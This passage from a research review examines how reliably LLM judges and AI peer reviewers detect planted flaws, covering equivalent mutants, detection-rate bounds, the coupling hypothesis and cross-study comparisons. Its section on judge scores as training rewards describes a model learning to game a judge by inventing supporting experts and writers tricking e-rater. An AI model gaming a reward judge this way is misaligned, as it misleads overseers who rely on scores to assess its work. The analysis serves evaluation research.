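Ballı recommends four steps before anyone calculates a result. For every combination of generating model, language and prompt, a researcher should read 15 to 20 items in full, report their average length, and report how many are copies, filler or fragments. If bad items make up more than single digits in percentage terms, the researcher should fix that condition or exclude it. The number of items comes from a simple formula. If a share $p$ of the items is faulty, the number a researcher must read to have a chance $C$ of seeing at least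 one is

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a 99% chance, that means 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are.

The protocol suits gross faults like Ballı's. In tests of arguments, the share of harmless mutants seems to be closer to 10% or 20%. At 10%, a sample of 20 items has an 88% chance of including at least one, but the reader also has to recognize it. A sentence that breaks off after two words is obvious, but recognizing a harmless deletion requires comparing the mutant with the original and judging whether it is worse. Twenty items are also too few to estimate the share accurately, and correcting the detection rate depends on that estimate.

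### What harmless mutants do to a detection rate

Suppose a judge detects 120 of 200 mutants, or 60%, and 20 of the 200 turn out to be equivalent. As in DeMillo's mutation score, the equivalent ones should not count, which leaves 180 valid mutants. If the judge had reacted to all 20 equivalent mutants, it caught only 100 real flaws, and its true rate is 100/180, or 56%. If it had reacted to none of them, the rate is 120/180, or 67%. In general, with $n$ mutants, $d$ detections and $e$ equivalent mutants,

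$$\frac{d-e}{n-e}\le\text{true detection rate}\le\frac{d}{n-e}$$

as long as $e$ is no larger than $d$ or the number of undetected mutants. A researcher who knows which mutants are equivalent can simply remove them. The range is useful when people have audited only a sample, so that the researcher knows roughly how many are equivalent but not which.

Neutral edits can narrow the range. If the judge reacts to 10% of them, it probably also reacted to about two of the 20 equivalent mutants, which leaves 118 detections out of 180 real flaws, or 66%. This estimate may be too high, because the judge may react more often to a failed attempt to do damage than to a paraphrase.

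The same calculation works for published results. The best system in the test by Nguyen and colleagues caught 71.6% of the planted errors. If 7 in 40 of all the planted errors were invalid, as in the audited sample, the true rate is between 66% and 87%. If only the two clearly harmless ones count as invalid, the range narrows to 70% to 75%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the five ambiguous cases, which more auditing might not resolve.

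Sampling error comes on top of this. GPT-5.5's 71 catches out of 100 in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* have a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.71\times0.29}{100}}\approx0.09$$

or about nine points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 62% to 80%. Even that is too precise, because the formula treats the errors as independent, and they came in groups of ten from ten papers. If a system understands one paper well and another badly, it will tend to catch or miss a paper's errors together. For groups of ten, the margin grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+9\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the same paper. A correlation of just 0.1 would widen it to about 12 points.

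This effect probably shows in the published interval for the 71.6% figure, 65.6% to 76.9%. At the benchmark's average of 45 errors per paper, the 24 papers would contain about 1,100 errors. If these were independent, the margin of error would be less than three points, but the published margin is nearly six. Planting more errors in the same few papers therefore adds less information than the same number of independent errors would.

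### The coupling hypothesis

A test can avoid all these problems and still be a poor measure of how well a judge catches natural mistakes. Software testers who plant bugs in code have the same problem. They assume that tests which catch simple errors also catch most complex ones, which is called the coupling hypothesis. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) points out that catching planted bugs, or mutants, is worthwhile only if this holds for real bugs.

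Researchers can check this because projects keep records of their bugs. *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better* (2016) did so with 258 recorded defects, using a method from Just and colleagues. For each defect, the method identifies the tests that expose it. A mutant is *coupled* to the defect if those tests detect the mutant and the others do not.

Suppose a shop should give a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, but a bug limits it to orders above 100. Only a test with an order of exactly 100 exposes the bug. A mutant of the corrected program sets the limit at 101. Tests with orders of 50 and 200 do not kill this mutant, but the test with an order of 100 does, so the mutant is coupled to the bug. A programmer who had written a test to kill the mutant would have caught the bug too.

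The evidence from software testing is mixed. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined 357 real faults in five Java programs and found that 73% were coupled to mutants (copies of a program with small planted changes) from common operators. Another 17% did not seem to be coupled to any mutant. Test sets that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even when they ran the same amount of code.

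In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) asked whether the number of tests explained the relationship between killing mutants and finding real bugs. A larger test set does more of both simply because it has more tests. Among test sets of the same size, the correlation was weak, though reaching a high mutation score still considerably improved the detection of real faults. Testers can therefore use mutants to improve their tests, but a modest difference in mutation score is weak evidence that one test set will find more real bugs than another.

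A tool that makes more mutants is more likely to produce a coupled one, so *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023) compared equal numbers of mutants from each tool. A long list of operators for prose would have the same advantage.

### Why coupling may fail in prose

The shop example works because the test is a fixed procedure. An order of exactly 100 will expose any fault that changes the result at that point, regardless of who made it or why. A judge has no such fixed inputs, so it may detect that a reversed conclusion clashes with the reasons but still miss a subtle conclusion that merely goes too far.

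Planted flaws may also fit the rest of the text differently from natural ones. A researcher who mistakes a correlation for a cause will usually repeat the mistake in the abstract, discussion and recommendations, so the paper is consistent. When a generator plants the same mistake in one sentence, the surrounding sentences still describe a correlation. A judge could catch the planted flaw by noticing this contradiction, without understanding causation, and then miss the natural one. Planted flaws can also be harder to catch, because a minimal edit to one number gives the reader fewer chances to notice it than a mistake that shapes the whole paper.

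Many natural faults can't be produced by making a single edit to a good text, such as deleting or reversing a sentence. For example, an essay may answer a slightly different question from the one it asks, or a study may measure something too loosely related to its topic.

### Planted and natural errors compared

In tests by Teo and colleagues, their reviewing system identified more than 70% of the contradictions planted in papers' main claims. On withdrawn papers, it identified the error given in the withdrawal notice 26% of the time when a similar criticism counted, and 16% when the match had to be exact. It found about four times as many contradictions of main claims as the best of three earlier systems, but its lead on withdrawn papers was smaller, at 26% to 18% under the lenient standard.

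The planted errors were probably easier to find than the errors in the withdrawn papers. People who read 50 of the planted errors found that 34% did not follow coherently from the neighboring sentences, which may have given them away. But the two sets also differ in other ways. Most of the withdrawn papers are in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was built for machine-learning conferences, and many withdrawal notices are vague. The errors in the withdrawn papers had also escaped the authors' checks before the papers appeared, so they may be harder to find than the average natural mistake.

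The arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues avoids most of these differences, because the inserted and natural errors came from the same task. The small model still recognized most of the inserted errors but few of its own, so it is not enough for planted errors to look realistic. Looking realistic also seems to be the easier requirement to meet. *CLFEC* (2026), a benchmark of errors in Chinese professional writing, asked two annotators whether errors looked natural. Each judged 71.5% of the benchmark's errors natural, compared with 79.5% and 89.5% of real ones.

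Tests with planted flaws might still rank evaluators correctly even if the detection rates don't carry over. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tested this with seven automatic measures of text quality, such as counts of the words a text shares with a reference answer. They had an LLM alter good texts at six levels, from harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication. A good measure's score should fall as the damage increases. They then compared the resulting ranking of the measures with one based on agreement with human ratings.

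The two rankings matched well for answers to questions about Czech and Slovak topics, with correlations as high as 0.96. For most translation pairs, they were only 0.27 to 0.54. For summaries, they ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending mainly on which model had planted the flaws. Most of these measures are far simpler than an LLM judge, but the results suggest that a ranking from planted flaws needs checking on each new task.

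A test's mix of errors may also differ from the mix in real papers. According to *Artificial Error Generation with Machine Translation and Syntactic Patterns* (2017), the error types in one earlier generator covered only 35.74% of the errors in a collection of real learners' writing. Suppose a judge catches 90% of arithmetic slips and 20% of unsupported conclusions. It will catch 55% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of each. If four in five serious mistakes in real papers are unsupported conclusions and the rest are arithmetic slips, it will catch only 34% of the serious mistakes in those papers.

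Litvak proposes weighting planted errors by how common each type is in real papers, but nobody yet knows those frequencies. One suggestion is to estimate them by counting the errors that AI reviewers find and scaling up the counts for types they usually miss. If reviewers catch a type 10% of the time, the true number is about ten times what they report. Litvak notes that this fails for any type that no system catches, because scaling up zero still gives zero. The seven deletions that every system missed may include such types.

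### When a judge's score becomes a target

A high detection rate is least reassuring when a developer uses the judge's scores as a training reward. The rate is an average over flaws that a researcher thought to plant, but training reinforces whatever earns a high score, including flaws nobody thought of.

Suppose a judge catches 95% of the flaws made by ten operators, but none of the operators invents an expert who agrees with the conclusion. The model being trained does this in 1% of its answers, and the invented expert raises the judge's score for those answers from 8 to 9. If the developer generates 100 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that the answer kept has an invented expert. Training on the judge's scores rewards the habit repeatedly, so the habit could spread to most answers while the measured detection rate stays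 at 95%.

In 2001, writers who knew what the e-rater program looked for tried to trick it, and its agreement with human readers fell sharply. Similarly, a judge's record on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how well it will assess answers from a model that has learned what the judge rewards.

When a judge's scores are used as training rewards, flaws that raise the score are more dangerous than flaws that leave it unchanged. If a flawed answer and a sound one earn the same reward, training does not directly favor the flawed one. In the FBI tests, however, GPT-4-Turbo usually preferred answers damaged by added assumptions. A detection rate counts these cases as ordinary misses, so researchers should also report how often a mutant scores higher than its original.

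Adding operators helps only with flaws that someone has already thought of. Training on planted flaws can also narrow what a critic looks for, as McAleese and colleagues saw with CriticGPT. A developer could instead have people periodically read the trained model's highest-scoring answers, add an operator for any new kind of flaw they find, and test the judge again before continuing training.

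## Why detection differs so much between studies

Published results range from planted flaws having no measurable effect on reviews to critics catching about four in five of them. The table lists the main experiments, starting with those that measured scores or average reviews and ending with those that tested whether a critic named the flaw.

| Study | Text | Planted flaw | Newest model tested | What counts as a catch | Control for false positives | Result |
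|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabra and colleagues | student essays | added, deleted or shuffled text | neural graders of about 2020 | lower score | human raters for comparison | scores rose on average |
| Walsh and Ivan | short test answers | repetition, wrong topic | GPT-5 | lower average score | padding, spelling errors | average fell from 3.11 to 1.69 for answers on the wrong skill |
| Doddapaneni and colleagues | model-written answers | one error of 22 kinds | GPT-4-Turbo and others of early 2024 | lower score | neutral edits | 14–43% of long-form errors |
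| Farrow and colleagues | medical answers | one wrong or missing fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.2 | lower rubric score | pairs in which the flawed answer won | mostly ties |
| Dycke and Gurevych | research papers | broken link between results and claims | GPT-4.1 | shift in average reviews | neutral edits | no significant effect |
| Li and colleagues | short explanations | false or missing statement | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | choosing the original | none, but guessing gives 50% | over 90% on most kinds of flaw |
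| Xi and colleagues | research papers | passage that undermines a claim | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | right passage among ten | none | 20–39% |
| Fang and colleagues | research papers | same flaws as Dycke and Gurevych | Qwen3.5-397B | flaw named | none | 2–27% |
| *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* | psychology papers | altered or deleted passages | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | flaw named | none | 30–71% |
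| Nguyen and colleagues | papers from eight fields | false claims, faulty equations, experiments and proofs | GPT-5.5 | right passage and explanation | none on these papers | 12–72% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | astrophysics and machine-learning papers | four types of error | GPT-5.5 | flaw named | undamaged copies | 1–81% |
| Delcourt and colleagues | software diagrams | missing, reversed or superfluous parts | gpt-5.3-codex | flaw named | undamaged diagrams | 82% |

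Most of the high detection rates come from experiments that told a recent model to list errors, while most of the low ones come from older models that gave a score or wrote an ordinary review. Because the model and the task both differ, comparing studies can't show which difference matters. Comparisons within one study are better evidence because the researchers change one thing and keep the flawed texts the same.

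### The same verdicts, counted differently

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, built 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. One proposal in each pair describes an experiment from a published machine-learning paper, and the other is a copy with one flaw added to its method. A typical proposal has about 1,050 words, and a typical edit changes 2% of the text. A model must choose which proposal is sounder, then choose again with the order swapped.

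Claude Opus 4.6 picked the sound proposal about 66% of the time, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of the pairs. It was therefore right in at least one order for 2 × 66 − 43 = 89% of them. Guessing would score 50%, 25% and 75% on these three measures.

Luck explains little of the difference. A second model checked Opus 4.6's stated reasons for the pairs it judged correctly in only one order, and found that they identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. So for about 42% of all pairs, Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in one order and preferred the flawed proposal in the other.

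A detection criterion without a control can also create spurious differences. GPT-4-Turbo caught between 14% and 43% of the long-form errors with the five scoring prompts that Doddapaneni and colleagues tried, but subtracting its rate of reaction to neutral edits leaves between 10 and 14 percentage points for all five.

### How "no effect" and "70% found" can both be true

A model that can find a flaw may not mention it in an ordinary review, and may barely lower the paper's score if it does. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. Working from the text alone, the models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers. Since their average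 scores for rejected and accepted papers differed by at most 0.2 points, one planted flaw is unlikely to lower a score by much more than that.

Suppose a model can name 70% of a set of flaws when told to look for them. In ordinary reviews it mentions only 30%, each mention lowers the score by 0.2 points, and scores have a standard deviation of one point. The flaws then lower the average score by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations. That is about the standard error of Dycke and Gurevych's test, so the test would find the shift significant only about one time in six. One paper could then correctly report no effect for this model, while another correctly reports that it finds 70% of errors.

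The numbers in this example are invented, but the later test by Fang and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. Some systems in that test named a fifth or more of the flaws that had left average reviews unchanged. Nobody seems to have repeated Dycke and Gurevych's test with GPT-5.5 or a newer model.

### Asking for errors instead of a score

A direct test of the instruction's effect would give one model the same flawed texts twice, asking only for a score the first time and for errors the second. No published experiment seems to have done this with any model. The closest studies change either less or more than this between conditions.

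Alharbi made a smaller change between conditions, adding a short instruction to check claims against the results, tables and figures. The same two models reviewed 55 papers containing 145 planted errors with and without this instruction, and both prompts asked for a full review with a score. The instruction raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%, which supports the view that ordinary reviewing hides some of a model's ability to find errors. But even with the instruction, 78% of the errors went unreported, so its absence was not the main reason these fairly old models failed to report errors.

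Detailed prompts had larger effects on some newer systems, more than doubling Claude Code's detection rate in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5's detection rate rose from 64% to 81% with the detailed prompt, while its objections to the undamaged copies fell from 131 to 69. This suggests that detailed prompts do more than increase the number of comments. General advice may not be enough, since adding a conference's reviewing guidelines did not help in Dycke and Gurevych's test.

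The number of comments does affect the detection rate when a system limits it. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same small model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in three setups. It caught 31% of the errors with a single prompt, 56% in OpenAIReview, and 21% in coarse, a system that reports only the five to ten most important problems. The low rate in coarse may reflect a sensible design choice to leave out minor errors.

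*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) changed both the instruction and the surrounding text. In one case, an analyst estimates customer retention from 2,400 customers and gives a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The interval should be more than fifty times as wide. When six models reviewed such a claim on its own, each identified the fault at least 95% of the time. The models then read claims of this kind in a workplace discussion with three other sources and had to give their own estimate. Across three subjects, their estimates moved toward the analyst's figure almost as much when the statistics were impossible as when they were valid.

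Whether an instruction to look for errors helps depends on the model that receives it. On Pradhan and Goley's scale, 0 means following the other sources and 1 means adopting the analyst's estimate. A checklist of statistical faults lowered GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics from 0.48 to 0.26, but its reliance on valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54. With the same checklist, two open models relied more on both kinds. These results partly contradict Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that warnings make models distrust everything.

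Misleading context can also hide a judge's ability to detect flaws. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. Given the texts of both standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of 24 such answers. When the researchers added a record that wrongly listed the old standard as still in force, Gemini caught 1 and GPT-5.5 caught 9. Telling the models that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches but also led to some false alarms.

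### Newer models

*Tampered ML* has the clearest evidence that newer models do better. On the same pairs, Opus 4.6 was right in both orders 43% of the time, compared with 77.9% for Claude Opus 5. Much of the gain is in consistency, since the share of pairs judged correctly in at least one order rose only from 89% to somewhere between 94% and 98%.

The size of the gain is uncertain because Ebadian and colleagues removed the pairs that a panel of models had already solved. This lowers the score of every model on the panel, so if the panel consisted of older models, the filter exaggerates the progress since then. People who checked a sample judged 86% of its pairs valid, so good judges could also disagree with the answer key on some pairs.

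Progress is less regular in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 caught 15 more errors than GPT-5.4, while Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking caught seven fewer than Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 also made more comments than GPT-5.4, and Opus 4.8 made fewer than Opus 4.6. Across all eleven systems, errors caught and number of comments have a rank correlation of 0.99, so the test can't separate better detection from a tendency to comment more. The older models were also run in March 2026 and the newer ones in June, and Litvak scored each batch with the software as it stood at the time.

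Differences between models of the same period can be as large as those between generations. Nguyen and colleagues found that, with a single prompt, detection ranged from 15% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 60% for GPT-5.5. They conclude that the model's strength matters more than the system around it. That holds for these two models, but OpenAIReview brought DeepSeek-V4-Flash close to GPT-5.5's unaided result.

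### The kind of flaw and the length of the text

The kind of flaw can affect the detection rate as much as any other factor. In Alharbi's ordinary reviews, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims when it read the text alone, but none of the reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising. Detection also differed widely between the operators that Delcourt and colleagues used.

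The evidence on length is much weaker. Delcourt and colleagues' judges did better on small diagrams than on large ones, but the large diagrams came from a different collection. Every model that Nguyen and colleagues tried did better when it read a paper in passages, though the passage-by-passage system also wrote more comments. Length can't explain all the differences, because Pradhan and Goley's models made mistakes on a short discussion. None of these studies planted the same flaw in a short and a long version of the same argument, which would be a better test.

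### Surface or weak models?

Two broader explanations fit much of this evidence. The first is that judges respond more to a text's surface than to its content, and that an instruction to find errors corrects this only temporarily. Some of the reasons models gave in *Tampered ML* support this explanation. One model identified that the flawed design leaked information the experiment should have withheld, but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak. Another favored the flawed design because it followed common practice. The judges in the study by Shah and colleagues also seem to have used resemblance as a shortcut. When they had both texts and no record, every document they wrongly reported as replaced had nearly the same title as the newer one.

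Pradhan and Goley looked for the cause inside two open 32-billion-parameter models. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to tell impossible statistics from valid ones. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the classifiers averaged 0.87 and 0.88 when the claim stood alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 when it appeared in the discussion. This suggests that the models no longer represented the fault in a usable form, at least where these classifiers could find it, though larger models may differ.

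The second explanation is that the early failures came from weak models and coarse scoring. Opus 5's result suggests that weak models played a part. Alharbi's nearly constant scores suggest that coarse scoring did too, as do the judges in *RealMath-Eval* that named a student's key error and still gave too many marks. But GPT-4-Turbo gained little from a wider scale, which is the main evidence that coarse scoring isn't the full explanation.

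The two explanations are compatible, since a stronger model may rely less on surface features, but they predict different results when a current model only has to give a score. If surface features matter most, the score should fall for incoherent or off-topic text but stay about the same when a fluent argument loses a premise it needs. A 100-point scale should make little difference, and the same model, when asked to find flaws, should name many that it does not penalize. If the problem was weak models and coarse scales, using a fine scale and averaging several scores should lower the score for most flaws the model can name. The drop should be larger than the one a paraphrase causes, and larger for serious flaws than for slight ones.

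Existing results do not settle which prediction is right. The ties that Farrow and colleagues found even with Gemini 3.1 Pro may come from gaps in the rubrics. Opus 5 usually chose the sound proposal, but it saw two nearly identical texts side by side, and the differences between them show a judge where to look.

The clearest way to tell the two readings apart would be to plant flaws that make a text look better, such as the false step in the cracked bridge argument that any cracked girder breaks within a week. The score a current model gives the text would stay the same or rise if the first reading is right, and fall if the second is.
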